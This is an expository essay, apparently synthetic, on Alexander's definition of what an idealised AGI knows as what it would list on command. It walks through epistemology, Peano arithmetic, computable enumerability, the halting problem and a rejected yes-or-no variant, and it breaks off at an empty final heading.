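# Defining what an artificial agent knows as what it would list on request

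## What it takes to say that a machine knows a sentence

In *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), the logician Samuel Allen Alexander proposed a definition of what it means for a machine to know a sentence of arithmetic. Roughly, the machine knows a sentence if it would list that sentence when commanded to list everything it knows. The definition is meant for artificial general intelligences (AGIs). Alexander has no formal definition of an AGI, but he assumes an idealised, deterministic machine that understands and obeys English commands.

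Alexander wanted the definition because he had been asked what it means for an AGI to know something. AGI researchers ask him this when he brings up a theorem from logic that they struggle with, which is that a suitably idealised machine cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness (the fact that whatever it knows is true). He got the same question when he proposed to measure a machine's intelligence by what it knows.

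An engineer can store a machine's code on its own disk, next to a note that reads "this is your code, and all you know is true". If storing a sentence were enough for knowing it, the machine would know both its own code and that all it knows is true, and the theorem would look plainly false. So anyone who wants to use the theorem has to say what else knowing requires, and philosophers have been working on that for almost 2,400 years without agreeing.

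### Truth, belief and justification

Modern discussions usually start from the claim that a person knows that P if and only if P is true, the person believes that P, and the person is justified in believing it. Philosophers call this the traditional analysis, but according to *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the label is partly a convenient fiction, because mainly the analysis's twentieth-century critics spelled it out.

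The truth condition is the least controversial. Eighty-four is not a prime number, so nobody knows that it is, however sure they feel. This feature of knowledge, that whatever someone knows is true, is called factivity. Allan Hazlett has argued that the English verb "know" is not factive, because people say that the spectators "knew" the home team would lose even when the team came back and won. Most epistemologists treat such remarks as exaggeration. Factivity requires truth but not proof. A sentence of arithmetic can be true although nobody is able to prove it, just as a coin that nobody checks may still have landed heads.

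Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to having settled the question than to thinking the answer likely. Colin Radford doubted that knowledge needs it. He imagined Albert, who takes a history quiz convinced that he is guessing and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. Albert gets most of the other questions right too, so he must have learned the dates and remembered them. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. The case matters for a definition that relies on lists, since Albert would presumably leave the date out if asked to write down everything he knows.

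The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. If William is confident for no reason that a coin will land tails, and it does, he had a true belief but no knowledge. Justification doesn't require being able to produce an argument. Most people have never tried to justify their belief that five plus five equals ten and would struggle to, but they still know it. Some philosophers also recognise a lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief. John Hawthorne gives the example of a teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The answer, one might think, is the number of students who say "Vienna" when asked. This comes close to what Alexander does with machines, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that most philosophers who accept the lightweight sense think there is also a stronger one, and that theories of knowledge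 are about the stronger sense.

Philosophers often trace the third condition to Plato's *Theaetetus*, a dialogue from about 369 BC that Alexander cites as perhaps the best example of the trouble. In it, Socrates asks Theaetetus, a young mathematician, what knowledge is. Theaetetus first gives examples, such as geometry and arithmetic, and Socrates replies that examples are not a definition. Theaetetus then proposes that knowledge is perception and, when that fails, that it is true belief. Socrates objects that a clever speaker in court can persuade jurors about a robbery none of them saw, in the short time the water-clock allows. If the jurors happen to reach the right verdict, they have a true belief based on hearsay, but they do not know what happened.

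That leaves true belief together with an account, or *logos*. Socrates tries out several meanings of "account", one of which is going through a thing's elements in order. Plato has him test this meaning with the example of a pupil who is learning to spell. The pupil correctly begins the name Theaetetus with TH and E, but begins Theodorus with T and E, so he does not know the syllable. He could be in the same position with every other syllable and still write "Theaetetus" correctly, letter by letter. He would then have a true belief and the elements in order, but not knowledge. The example is a problem for anyone who wants to judge knowledge by written output, because the pupil spells "Theaetetus" correctly without this knowledge. However, his misspelling of "Theodorus", which reveals that he lacks it, is also written output.

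According to *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dialogue rejects all three of its proposed definitions of knowledge and ends in an impasse.

The modern version of the impasse dates from Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), which describes two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to him, Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, yet it seems clear that he does not know it, since he inferred it from the false belief that Jones would get the job.

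Adding a condition that the belief must not rest on a false step does not fix the analysis, because a belief can be true by luck even when it comes straight from perception, without inference. Philosophers have since tried conditions about reliability, causes, and what the person would have believed had things been different. No analysis has won wide acceptance, and some philosophers now doubt that knowledge has one.

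### Arithmetic with a symbol for knowledge

Alexander asks only about sentences in one small formal language, which starts from Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on.

PA has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the next number after", so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). It also has signs for addition, multiplication and equality, variables such as x and y, and the usual logical vocabulary: ¬ for "not", → for "if … then", ∀x for "for every number x" and ∃x for "there is a number x". The axioms, as Alexander (2018), in *A machine that knows its own code*, lists them, are these:

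- ∀x(S(x) ≠ 0)
- ∀x∀y(S(x) = S(y) → x = y)
- ∀x(x + 0 = x)
- ∀x∀y(x + S(y) = S(x + y))
- ∀x(x · 0 = 0)
- ∀x∀y(x · S(y) = x · y + x)
- induction: if 0 has some property, and S(x) has it whenever x does, then every number has it.

Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that the language can express, but a program can check whether a formula belongs to the family. Proofs from the axioms can be short. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 starts with S(0) + S(0). The fourth axiom turns this into S(S(0) + 0), and the third turns that into S(S(0)), which is 2.

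In logic, a sentence is a formula with no free variables. The formula x² > 0 is not a sentence because x is free. Nothing in the formula fixes what x stands for, so it is neither true nor false until someone supplies a number. Adding ∀x in front gives ∀x(x² > 0), which is a sentence, though a false one, because 0² is not greater than 0. One can ask whether a machine knows this sentence, but one would have to specify x before asking whether it knows x² > 0.

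Epistemic Arithmetic (EA), which Alexander credits to Stewart Shapiro, adds a symbol, K, for knowledge. K(1 + 1 = 2) can be read as "I know that 1 + 1 = 2" or "the knower knows that 1 + 1 = 2". K can also apply to sentences that already contain it, so K(K(1 + 1 = 2)) means that the knower knows that it knows that 1 + 1 = 2. Factivity becomes K(φ) → φ, where φ stands for any sentence. A machine can satisfy this principle without knowing that it does. It knows its own factivity only if K(K(φ) → φ) also holds.

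The language does not settle which sentences beginning with K are true. A logician who is inventing a machine can decide which ones are. In the 2018 paper, Alexander picks a set of axioms and stipulates that K(φ) is true exactly when φ follows from them. Nobody can object, since the machine exists only as he defines it. But an AGI that somebody else has built comes with no such set of axioms, so the researchers still have to ask what would make K(1 + 1 = 2) true of it.

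### Lists that never settle a question

The machine must compute its output, and there are theorems about what computation can do. The usual model of computation is the Turing machine, an abstract computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. According to *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, Turing argued that such machines can do anything a human being could do by following a definite method. Alexander's assumption that an AGI is deterministic means that a Turing machine could compute the AGI's outputs from its inputs.

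Some programs stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, which of the two will happen, and no program can do it. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof. Suppose there were a program that always gave the right answer. Use it to build another program, q, which takes the text of a program p as its input and asks whether p would halt when given its own text. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop, and if the answer is no, q stops at once. Now give q its own text. It halts if and only if it does not halt, which is impossible, so there was no such program to begin with. (Textbooks often credit this argument to Turing's paper of 1936. The word "halt" does not occur there. Hamkins and Nenu find the argument in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene and the name in a 1958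 book by Martin Davis, though they think some credit to Turing is reasonable, since he proved closely related results.)

A set is computable if some program can determine, in finite time, whether any given item belongs to it. The even numbers and the primes are both computable. A set is computably enumerable if some program can list its members, leaving none out, even if the list never ends. Every computable set is computably enumerable, because a program can test all the candidates in order and print the ones that belong to the set.

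A machine may be able to list every member of a set without being able to decide whether a given item belongs to it. The set of programs that halt is an example. A machine can list them by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, writing down any program that stops. Every program that halts will eventually be listed. But if a program has not appeared after a billion rounds, it may run forever or stop in the next round, and there is no general way to tell which. If a machine could also list the programs that never halt, it could decide every case by running both lists side by side and waiting for the program to appear on one of them. Since no general method for deciding exists, no program can produce that second list.

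The standard example for Alexander's purposes is the set of theorems of PA, the sentences provable from its axioms. A proof is a finite series of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and a program can check whether a given series is a proof. So a program can go through all finite series of formulas and print the last line of each proof whenever that line is a sentence, and every theorem will eventually appear.

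However, no program can decide which sentences are theorems. For every Turing machine, there is a sentence of PA that states that the machine halts. If the machine halts, its run is finite, so PA can verify the run step by step and prove the sentence. If the machine never halts, the sentence is false, so PA does not prove it, assuming (as Alexander explicitly does) that PA is true. A program that could decide which sentences are theorems would therefore solve the halting problem.

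Watching the list for either φ or its negation ¬φ does not get around this, because PA may prove neither, even though one of the two must be true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentences neither provable nor refutable, and for those the wait never ends. This incompleteness depends on having multiplication as well as addition. The theory of the natural numbers with addition alone proves or refutes every one of its sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* notes, and a program can decide it.

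Suppose a machine knows exactly the theorems of PA and prints them one after another. Someone watching the output can confirm that the machine knows a given sentence by waiting for it to appear. If the sentence has not appeared, no general method can confirm that the machine does not know it, however long one waits. The question of what the machine knows can still have a definite answer, even though no program can decide, for every sentence, whether the machine knows it.

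We still have to tie K to something that a real machine does. An operational definition gives a term its meaning by naming a test whose result decides whether, or how, the term applies. For instance, some calculators return 1 for 0⁰ and others return an error message, and one can define "the 0⁰ of" a calculator as whatever it returns. Alexander, who gives this example, thinks that the calculators that treat 0⁰ as undefined are wrong, but the definition applies to them too, because it depends only on what each calculator displays.

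## The definition: a sentence is known if the machine would list it on request

For an AGI, the test is a command in English. Alexander states it in his Definition 1. Let X be an AGI and let φ be any sentence of EA. Then X knows φ if and only if X would eventually include φ in its list if somebody gave it this command:

> "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know."

K(1 + 1 = 2) is true of a machine if the machine would respond to the command with a list that eventually contains 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody has to give the command, just as nobody has to drop a glass for it to be true that the glass would break. There is also no deadline, so a sentence counts as known even if it would take a trillion years to appear.

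The sentence φ may itself contain K. By the definition, a machine knows K(1 + 1 = 2) if it would list K(1 + 1 = 2). Alexander assumes the machine would list this sentence if and only if it knows, in its own sense of "know", that it knows, in that same sense, that 1 + 1 = 2. The machine therefore uses its own meaning of K, while researchers applying the definition use Alexander's. This difference is harmless only if both meanings apply to the same sentences.

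### The forerunner of 2011

The idea came before the definition. Alexander (2018), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, which dates from 2011 although the current copy carries a later date, asked readers to imagine asking a conscious or intelligent machine for everything it knows. The machine would begin with statements like "1 + 1 = 2" and "there are infinitely many primes", and would also report on itself, as in "I know that 1 + 1 = 2". If asked to use only the language of arithmetic with K added, it would write that last report as K(1 + 1 = 2). Alexander remarked that, even without knowing anything else about the machine, one can say that this list is computably enumerable, provided that nobody disturbs the machine while it works.

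Intelligent computers were outside the scope of the paper, so he then studied only computably enumerable sets of formulas and called each such set a machine. One of his examples is a know-nothing machine, which answers the request with an empty list. Another lists every formula, including 0 ≠ 0. Because each machine is just its list, nobody can dispute what it knows.

The 2020 definition again concerns an imagined machine, which somebody may have built for quite different purposes and which may have its own idea of what knowing is, so the definition may fit it badly. Earlier that year, Alexander (2020) gave a looser version in a footnote to *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*: an AGI knows a fact if and only if it would list that fact when commanded to spend eternity listing all the facts it knows. He also assumed there that an AGI knows whatever follows logically from what it knows. Definition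 1 drops that assumption and replaces "facts" with the sentences of EA, which are exact strings of symbols, so there can be no argument about whether a given one is on the list.

### What the machine has to be like

Alexander does not define AGI, so everything depends on what he assumes about it. He assumes that the machine repeatedly reads input from its surroundings and outputs English words that a Turing machine could compute from the input so far. This requirement is stronger than the everyday sense of "deterministic", because one can describe imaginary devices that follow fixed laws but that no program could imitate. It also excludes machines that make random choices. The definition needs this exclusion because a machine that might give a different list each time has no single list that it would give.

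The machine also understands English well enough for practical purposes. If someone says "Tell us the value of 1 + 1", it replies with something like "2" or "1 + 1 = 2". It can use philosophically tricky words like "know", because casual English speakers can. Someone who hears "Do you know that 1 + 1 = 2?" answers without first worrying about the nature of knowledge, and Alexander sees no reason why an AGI should worry about it either. Some researchers would apply the term AGI to systems that adapt well or find patterns well but cannot communicate at all, though Alexander thinks few people hold this view. His definition could not be used on such systems as they stand, because they cannot receive or answer the command.

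Alexander also assumes that the AGI explicitly follows commands, or is "under explicit control", a phrase he takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Applied to the command in Definition 1, this means that the machine lists every sentence it knows, in its own sense of "knows", and no others. We can call this the obedience assumption.

To explain how the machine differs from a person, Alexander imagines telling a person to recite the prime numbers until further notice, then waiting silently. The person would eventually get tired and stop, probably after making some arithmetical mistakes. The AGI would go on forever without a mistake. Alexander deliberately ignores limits such as finite memory and the end of the world, just as the theory of computation gives a Turing machine an endless tape and unlimited time.

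The machine needs unlimited memory because it may know infinitely many sentences, such as 0 = 0, 1 = 1, and so on for every number. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many possible states. If it receives no new input, it must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. It could therefore list only finitely many different sentences.

Finally, the machine works alone. Its knowledge may change as it observes the world, so Alexander adds in a remark that what it knows at a given instant is what it would list if it were given the command at that instant and immediately secluded from distracting observations. Observations can affect even knowledge of arithmetic, because people learn much of their mathematics from others. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), also by Alexander, describes an agent that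 accepts a claim about infinite numbers because it trusts the maths professor who made it. If the professor could walk in while a machine was listing what it knows, the list might come to include things the machine had not known when it received the command. The agents in the 2019 paper receive a similar command, and Alexander suggests isolating them by severing all their sensory inputs. He admits that some might respond by uttering 1 = 0 out of spite. The 2020 definition excludes such cases by requiring the machine to be obedient.

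The machine can still think while secluded, though. Suppose that at noon a machine has never considered whether 2⁶¹ − 1 is prime, and someone then gives it the command. While listing, it correctly works out that the number is prime and adds this to the list at one o'clock. According to Definition 1, the machine already knew this at noon, although most people would say that it found out at one.

In the 2019 paper, the command asks for all the facts "that you can think of, that you know to be true", and Alexander describes the agents as having all eternity for introspection. He explains that logicians usually idealise agents in this way, assuming for instance that an agent who knows A and knows that A implies B also knows B, because otherwise the noise and arbitrariness of what real agents happen to have thought of would obscure the structure of knowledge. The 2020 command no longer mentions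 what the machine can think of, so a machine could take "know" to mean "know already" and list only what it had worked out by noon. Definition 1 would accept that list too.

Alexander compares his idealised AGI with a frictionless plane in physics. He takes the comparison from Goertzel's 2014 survey *Artificial General Intelligence*, which includes "universalist" designs among the main kinds of AGI. No real plane is frictionless, but a physicist who ignores friction can easily calculate how fast a block slides down a slope, and the answer is nearly right if the slope is icy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, philosophers call deliberate distortions like this Galilean idealisations, after Galileo, who used them when a situation was too complicated to tackle directly. Alexander likewise hopes that understanding the simplified AGI will help with more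 realistic ones. He also suggests that it might serve as a very idealised stand-in for human cognition.

### Why the definition is not circular

The definition looks circular because it explains "know" using a command that itself contains the word "know". Alexander replies that the machine's response depends on how the machine understands the command, not on how human speakers do. The machine's outputs depend on its inputs, and philosophers' conclusions about the word "know" don't change them. He compares this with contextualism, the view that the meaning of "know" can vary with the speaker's situation, which he associates with the philosopher Timothy Williamson.

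The first of his three examples keeps the same test but changes the word being defined from "knows" to "groks". A machine "groks" a sentence if and only if it would list that sentence when commanded to enumerate all the EA-sentences which it knows. This definition is not circular, because the word "grok" does not occur in the command.

The second example is about a made-up colour. Bob decides, without telling Alice, that "blurple" is the colour of the card she would choose if he ran up to her with a red card and a blue card and demanded that she choose the blurple one, with no time for questions. If she would grab the red card, then blurple is red. Bob's definition uses a demand that contains the word "blurple", but Alice's choice can't depend on a definition she has never heard.

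The third example is a calculator asked to compute 0⁰. Its makers fixed the answer in advance, so it does not depend on what the user means by "0⁰".

Alexander is right that none of these definitions is circular, but a noncircular definition can still have nothing to do with the word it defines. Bob's definition works even though Alice has no idea what blurple is, because it counts whatever she does as an answer. Alexander's definition would work just as well on a machine that attached no meaning to "know" and responded to the command by copying out every second sentence of a logic textbook. If Alexander had kept the word "grok", an AGI researcher could have accepted the definition immediately and then asked what grokking has to do with knowing. Alexander answers that question with Theorem 1, below.

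Alexander states that this defence against circularity requires the machine to be separate from whoever applies the definition. A person or an AGI can therefore apply it to AGIs they create, but not to their own knowledge.

Alexander does not describe what would go wrong otherwise, but the blurple case shows it. If Alice learns Bob's definition, his demand becomes "choose the card that you will choose", and either card satisfies it. Similarly, a machine that adopted Definition 1 as its own understanding of "know" would take the command to mean "list the sentences that you would list". It could comply by listing nothing or by listing every sentence of EA. This is not a contradiction, but the command no longer gives the machine a reason to choose one list over another. The definition therefore works only if the machine already understands "know" in some other way.

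### One test for machines that work differently

Definition 1 applies to any AGI that obeys commands in English, whatever is inside it. A definition based on one machine's internals might not apply to another. Alexander imagines scientists who examine one particular AGI, discover how its knowledge works, and define what it knows as, say, the contents of its Memory Bank 35. The next AGI may function completely differently and have no Memory Bank 35, so the scientists would have to start again. Alexander likens the approach in Definition 1 to a proposal by Daniel Elton, who argued that people should let an AI explain itself rather than try to interpret the low-level details of its neural network.

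This is what Alexander needs, because the theorems he wants to use are about all idealised knowing machines, not one design. But the same test may detect different things in different machines. Suppose one AGI lists a sentence as known only when it has a proof, and another does so whenever it is confident enough. Both can obey the command perfectly, and both lists will count as knowledge under Definition 1. Alexander accepts this, writing that different AGIs may have different internal definitions of knowledge and that his definition works equally well for all of them.

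### Two theorems about the list

Theorem 1 connects the definition with the machine's own notion. For any AGI X and any EA-sentence φ, X knows φ according to Definition 1 if and only if X knows φ according to its own understanding of knowledge. The proof has two steps:

1. By Definition 1, X knows φ if and only if X would list φ on command.
2. By the obedience assumption, X would list φ on command if and only if X knows φ in its own sense.

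The definition relies almost entirely on the machine obeying the command. The machine also has to understand enough English to recognise that the command is about what it knows, and it needs endless time and memory because there may be infinitely many sentences to list. It has to order them so that each one comes up after finitely many steps. If it tried to list 0 = 0, 1 = 1, 2 = 2 and so on before anything else, it would never reach the other sentences, so it has to mix the different kinds.

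Theorem 1 depends on its second step, which Alexander assumes rather than proves. If someone doubts that a particular machine's list matches the machine's own notion of knowledge, the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. It does show that, for obedient machines, the definition adds no third notion of knowledge alongside the machine's own.

By Theorem 2, the set of sentences that an AGI knows under Definition 1 is computably enumerable. Alexander proves this in one sentence, noting that it follows from determinism. In full, the argument is that the machine has received only finitely many inputs when the command arrives, so a program can simulate the machine, feed it those inputs and then the command, and give it nothing further. Whenever the simulated machine outputs a sentence of EA, the program prints it. The program therefore prints exactly the sentences that the machine would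 list.

Alexander describes a program like this in the Knight-Darwin paper, where the list consists of notations for infinite numbers. The program, Sim(c), simulates an AGI with code c that wakes up in an empty room and is told to spend eternity listing such notations. Pasting a particular AGI's code into Sim gives the program for that AGI. Nobody has to run this program, and running it might take far too long. Theorem 2 requires only that a suitable program exists, so nobody even has to know the AGI's code.

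Two of the assumptions are essential here. Without determinism, there might be no program to simulate the machine. Without seclusion, the list could depend on whatever the machine saw or heard while producing it, and the simulation would have to predict the outside world as well. Obedience plays no part. If a machine lies, or misunderstands the command and recites nursery rhymes with the odd equation in them, the set of EA-sentences in its output is still computably enumerable. (Asking the machine about one sentence at a time, and counting the sentences to which it answers "yes", would give a different kind of set, which is why Alexander rejects that simpler definition.)

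Alexander extends the definition to formulas with free variables by replacing each variable with a term that names a particular number. For example, let φ be a formula with the free variable x that expresses "the xth Turing machine eventually halts". A machine knows φ for x = 3 if it would list the sentence formed by replacing x with S(S(S(0))).

This gives a definite meaning to more complicated claims about knowledge, such as

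∃x(¬K(φ) ∧ ¬K(¬φ)),

where ∧ means "and". Alexander works through the translation step by step. The claim is true of a machine if there is some number n for which the machine would list neither the sentence that the nth Turing machine halts nor the sentence that it doesn't. He does not go on to ask which machines it is true of, but Theorem 2 provides an answer. It is true of every AGI that lists no false sentences about halting. If such an AGI listed one sentence or the other for every n, then a program could solve the halting problem by simulating the AGI and waiting to see which of the two appeared. So every AGI of this kind is ignorant about some Turing machine, even though it has forever to think about it.

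### A machine that cannot obey

The sentences that an AGI knows in its own sense are the ones it would list (Theorem 1), and some program can print that list (Theorem 2). The set of these sentences must therefore be computably enumerable. Alexander does not draw this conclusion, but it limits what an AGI can mean by "know", which he wanted to leave to the AGI.

Suppose a machine knows a sentence of arithmetic exactly when the sentence is true. Even leaving aside sentences that contain K, no program can print exactly the truths of arithmetic, because it could then be used to list all and only the Turing machines that never halt, which is impossible. Arithmetical truth is even further out of reach than this shows, because no formula in the language of arithmetic defines it, while every computably enumerable set of numbers has a formula that does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,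 Gödel first arrived at incompleteness by noticing that truth is undefinable in this way.

To obey the command, the machine would have to list every truth of arithmetic and no falsehoods. It can't do this even if it is willing, so it will leave out some truths or include some falsehoods. Definition 1 still determines what the machine knows, because the machine will list something or nothing, and Theorem 2 still holds for whatever it lists. But the result no longer agrees with the machine's own notion, and this agreement was the point of Theorem 1.

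The same problem arises for more modest notions of knowledge, on which a machine doesn't think it knows every truth of arithmetic, just as casual English speakers certainly don't think they do. Suppose a machine assumes that each Turing machine never halts unless it sees that Turing machine halt. Suppose also that it counts an assumption about halting as knowledge if it will never have to give that assumption up. This is a fairly natural idea, since people often withdraw a claim to know something when new evidence turns up against it. The assumptions that this machine never gives up are exactly the ones about Turing machines that really do run forever, and no program can list all of those and no others. The machine may have to take back an assumption it lists early, which Definition 1 doesn't provide for, but it may wait forever if it holds off until no contrary evidence could still arrive.

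Alexander could reply that he assumed obedience from the beginning. A machine that cannot obey the command is not an AGI in his sense, so it is not a counterexample to Theorem 1, just as a rough slope is not a counterexample to a calculation about a frictionless one. He could add that logicians had already restricted themselves in the same way. In the 2019 paper, for example, Alexander counts a knowing agent as mechanical only if a Turing machine can enumerate what it knows. This reply protects the theorem, but it is less clear that the comparison with friction is sound.

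The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on models describes Ronald Laymon's condition for applying conclusions about an idealised system to a real one. The closer the real system comes to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal behaviour. A block sliding down a slope meets this condition. If the slope has angle θ, the block accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where g is the acceleration of free fall and μ measures the friction. As μ approaches zero, the acceleration approaches g sin θ, the value for a frictionless slope.

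Unlimited memory and time meet the condition only in part. Each sentence on the ideal machine's list appears after finitely many steps, so a real machine running the same program would also reach it with enough memory and time. But a machine with finite memory lists only finitely many sentences, and a program can decide whether a sentence is in a finite set by looking it up in a table, so the set remains computable however much memory one adds. Only the ideal machine can have a set of known sentences that a program can list but not decide. Physicists meet similar cases, especially in the theory of phase transitions, where a system at the ideal limit may behave differently from systems that fall short of it. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret those cases.

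The obedience assumption is less like a physicist's decision to ignore friction, which sets aside an obstacle. The machine that equates knowing with truth already has unlimited memory and time, makes no arithmetical mistakes and tries to do as it is told, so no such obstacle remains. It still fails to obey because of what it means by "know", and only a different notion of knowledge would make it obedient. The obedience assumption is therefore partly an assumption about meaning. Alexander's claim that the definition works equally well whatever an AGI's internal definition of knowledge may be is too strong. The definition assigns a list to every deterministic machine that takes the command, but the list can match the machine's own notion of knowledge only if some program could list the sentences that fall under that notion. This may matter little for Alexander's purposes, since the theorems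 he wants to apply to AGIs are about machines whose knowledge is computably enumerable anyway.

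## A machine asked for yes or no instead of a list

An endless list is a roundabout way to find out whether a machine knows that 1 + 1 = 2. It would be quicker to ask. Alexander therefore considers a simpler definition, on which a machine knows φ if and only if it would answer "yes" to this question:

> "Do you know φ? (Yes or no)"

He says that a machine "quick-knows" the sentences that pass this test. But he rejects the test as a definition of idealised knowledge, mainly because a machine that always answers the question and never says "yes" to a falsehood must fail at some elementary piece of reasoning.

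### Why a program can decide the yes-answers

Alexander's Theorem 3 states that the sentences to which an AGI would answer "yes" form a computable set. He again gives a one-sentence proof from determinism, which is easy to fill in. A program simulates the machine, asks it about φ, gives it no other input and waits for the reply. The sentence φ belongs to the set if and only if the reply is "yes". A reply always comes, whereas someone who simulates the machine's list may wait forever for a sentence that isn't on it.

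The theorem requires one program that handles every sentence. Halpern, Moses and Vardi point out in *Algorithmic Knowledge* that a program for a single sentence would be useless. For any given sentence, either a program that always outputs "Yes" or one that always outputs "No" is right, but an agent that could run both still couldn't work out the answer unless it knew which one to use.

Alexander thinks that Theorem 3 already counts against the yes-or-no definition. He quotes Aristotle's remark that it is difficult to be aware of whether one knows, and he finds it more plausible that a program can list what an agent knows than that a program can decide it. The quotation gives him little support, and his Theorem 4 is a better argument. Aristotle was talking about whether one knows a thing from its principles, and a question can be difficult even when a program can answer it. For example, a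 program can decide whether any sentence about the natural numbers that uses only addition is true. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that the number of steps any such program needs in the worst cases grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sentence.

### The theorem that a truthful machine must miss

Suppose that a machine does not say "yes" to any false sentence. According to Theorem 4, at least one of these is then true:

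- There is an axiom of PA to which the machine does not say "yes".
- There are sentences ψ and φ such that the machine says "yes" to ψ and to ψ → φ, but not to φ.

Logicians call the step from ψ and ψ → φ to φ modus ponens. The proof of Theorem 4 uses the fact that modus ponens is the only rule of inference that proofs in PA need. Here is a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 in that style:

1. ∀x(x + 0 = x) (axiom)
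2. ∀x(x + 0 = x) → S(0) + 0 = S(0) (logic)
3. S(0) + 0 = S(0) (from 1 and 2)
4. ∀x∀y(x + S(y) = S(x + y)) (axiom)
5. ∀x∀y(x + S(y) = S(x + y)) → S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) (logic)
6. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) (from 4 and 5)
7. S(0) + 0 = S(0) → (S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) → S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0))) (logic)
8. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0) → S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)) (from 3 and 7)
9. S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)) (from 6 and 8)

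Lines 2, 5 and 7 are true by logic alone. Logical truths like these count as axioms too, which is why modus ponens can be the only rule. The axiom a machine misses could therefore be one of them rather than one of the familiar axioms about numbers.

Suppose a machine says "yes" to every axiom but not to line 9. The first line of the proof to which it does not say "yes" cannot be an axiom, so it must be line 3, 6, 8 or 9. Each of those follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, and the machine said "yes" to both, so it has failed one step of modus ponens.

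The same reasoning works for any theorem that the machine misses, so Alexander only has to prove that it misses one. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that the machine said "yes" to every theorem of PA. Since it affirms no falsehoods, it would say "yes" to the sentence that a given Turing machine halts exactly when that Turing machine does halt. By Theorem 3, a program could work out these answers and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. There is therefore a theorem to which the machine does not say "yes". Alexander calls such theorems elusive.
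2. Pick an elusive theorem φ whose shortest proof has as few lines as that of any elusive theorem. If φ is an axiom, the machine has missed an axiom.
3. If φ is not an axiom, it follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines of its proof, ψ and ψ → φ. Cutting the proof off at either line leaves a shorter proof of that line, so neither line is elusive. The machine says "yes" to both of them but not to φ.

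Suppose a machine recognises every axiom and, for any other sentence, searches all proofs of up to a million symbols, answering "yes" if it finds a proof of the sentence and "no" otherwise. It always answers, and it never affirms a falsehood. But it may find a proof of ψ with 600,000 symbols and a proof of ψ → φ with another 600,000, while every proof of φ is over the limit. It then answers "yes" to ψ and to ψ → φ, but "no" to φ. A higher limit would only move such failures to longer proofs.

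Theorem 4 guarantees only one failure, but the argument in the first step yields infinitely many elusive theorems. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could store them in a table, add them to the machine's yes-answers and so solve the halting problem. The condition about falsehoods is essential, because a machine that answers "yes" to everything accepts all the axioms and never fails modus ponens.

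Alexander concludes that the yes-or-no definition is poor because an AGI should certainly know the axioms of PA and be able to apply a rule as simple as modus ponens.

### A machine that never has to say no

Theorem 3 depends on the machine always replying, an assumption Alexander does not state. Determinism doesn't guarantee a reply, since a deterministic program can run forever.

Suppose a machine, when asked whether it knows φ, searches without limit for a proof of φ in PA. If it finds one, it says "yes". If there is none, it searches forever and never replies. It would say "yes" to exactly the theorems of PA, which a program can list but not decide. The machine accepts every axiom, never fails modus ponens and, assuming PA is true, affirms no falsehoods. Theorem 3 is false of this machine, so the proof of Theorem 4 does not apply to it.

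Any machine that can list what it knows can also answer this way. When asked about φ, it silently goes through its list and says "yes" if it reaches φ. It would therefore say "yes" to exactly the sentences it would list. So the two definitions differ because one requires an answer to every question, not because the machine is asked about one sentence at a time.

Alexander could reply that the words "(Yes or no)" rule out silence, so an obedient machine has to give one answer or the other. But this reply causes a problem for the listing definition that he does not address. Suppose an AGI answers every such question correctly by its own notion of knowledge. By Theorem 3, what it knows in that sense is a computable set. By the obedience assumption, it would list exactly the same sentences. The two definitions then agree about this AGI, so Theorem 4 also applies to its list. If the list contains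 no falsehoods, it lacks an axiom of PA or is not closed under modus ponens.

To keep the advantage of the list, Alexander has to allow for AGIs that can list exactly what they know but cannot correctly answer every yes-or-no question about whether they know something. For example, a machine that knows exactly the theorems of Peano arithmetic can list them, but no program could correctly answer "no" for every sentence the machine does not know. The best reason for preferring the list seems to be that it never requires the machine to report that it doesn't know something, so it works for a wider range of notions of knowledge.

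Letting the machine say "I can't tell" would not help. Halpern and colleagues had already proposed a similar formal definition, in which an agent knows a fact if its algorithm outputs "Yes" when given the fact and the agent's data. The algorithm can also output "No", meaning that the agent does not know the fact (not that the fact is false), or "?", meaning that the agent cannot compute whether it knows. But the algorithm always stops, so the facts that get a "Yes" still form a computable set. Theorem 4 therefore applies to these agents too, provided that their algorithms never answer "Yes" to a falsehood. Halpern and colleagues would be unlikely to consider this a defect, because they wanted a model of agents who do not know everything that follows from what they know.

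### Knowing a theorem 10³⁰ years early

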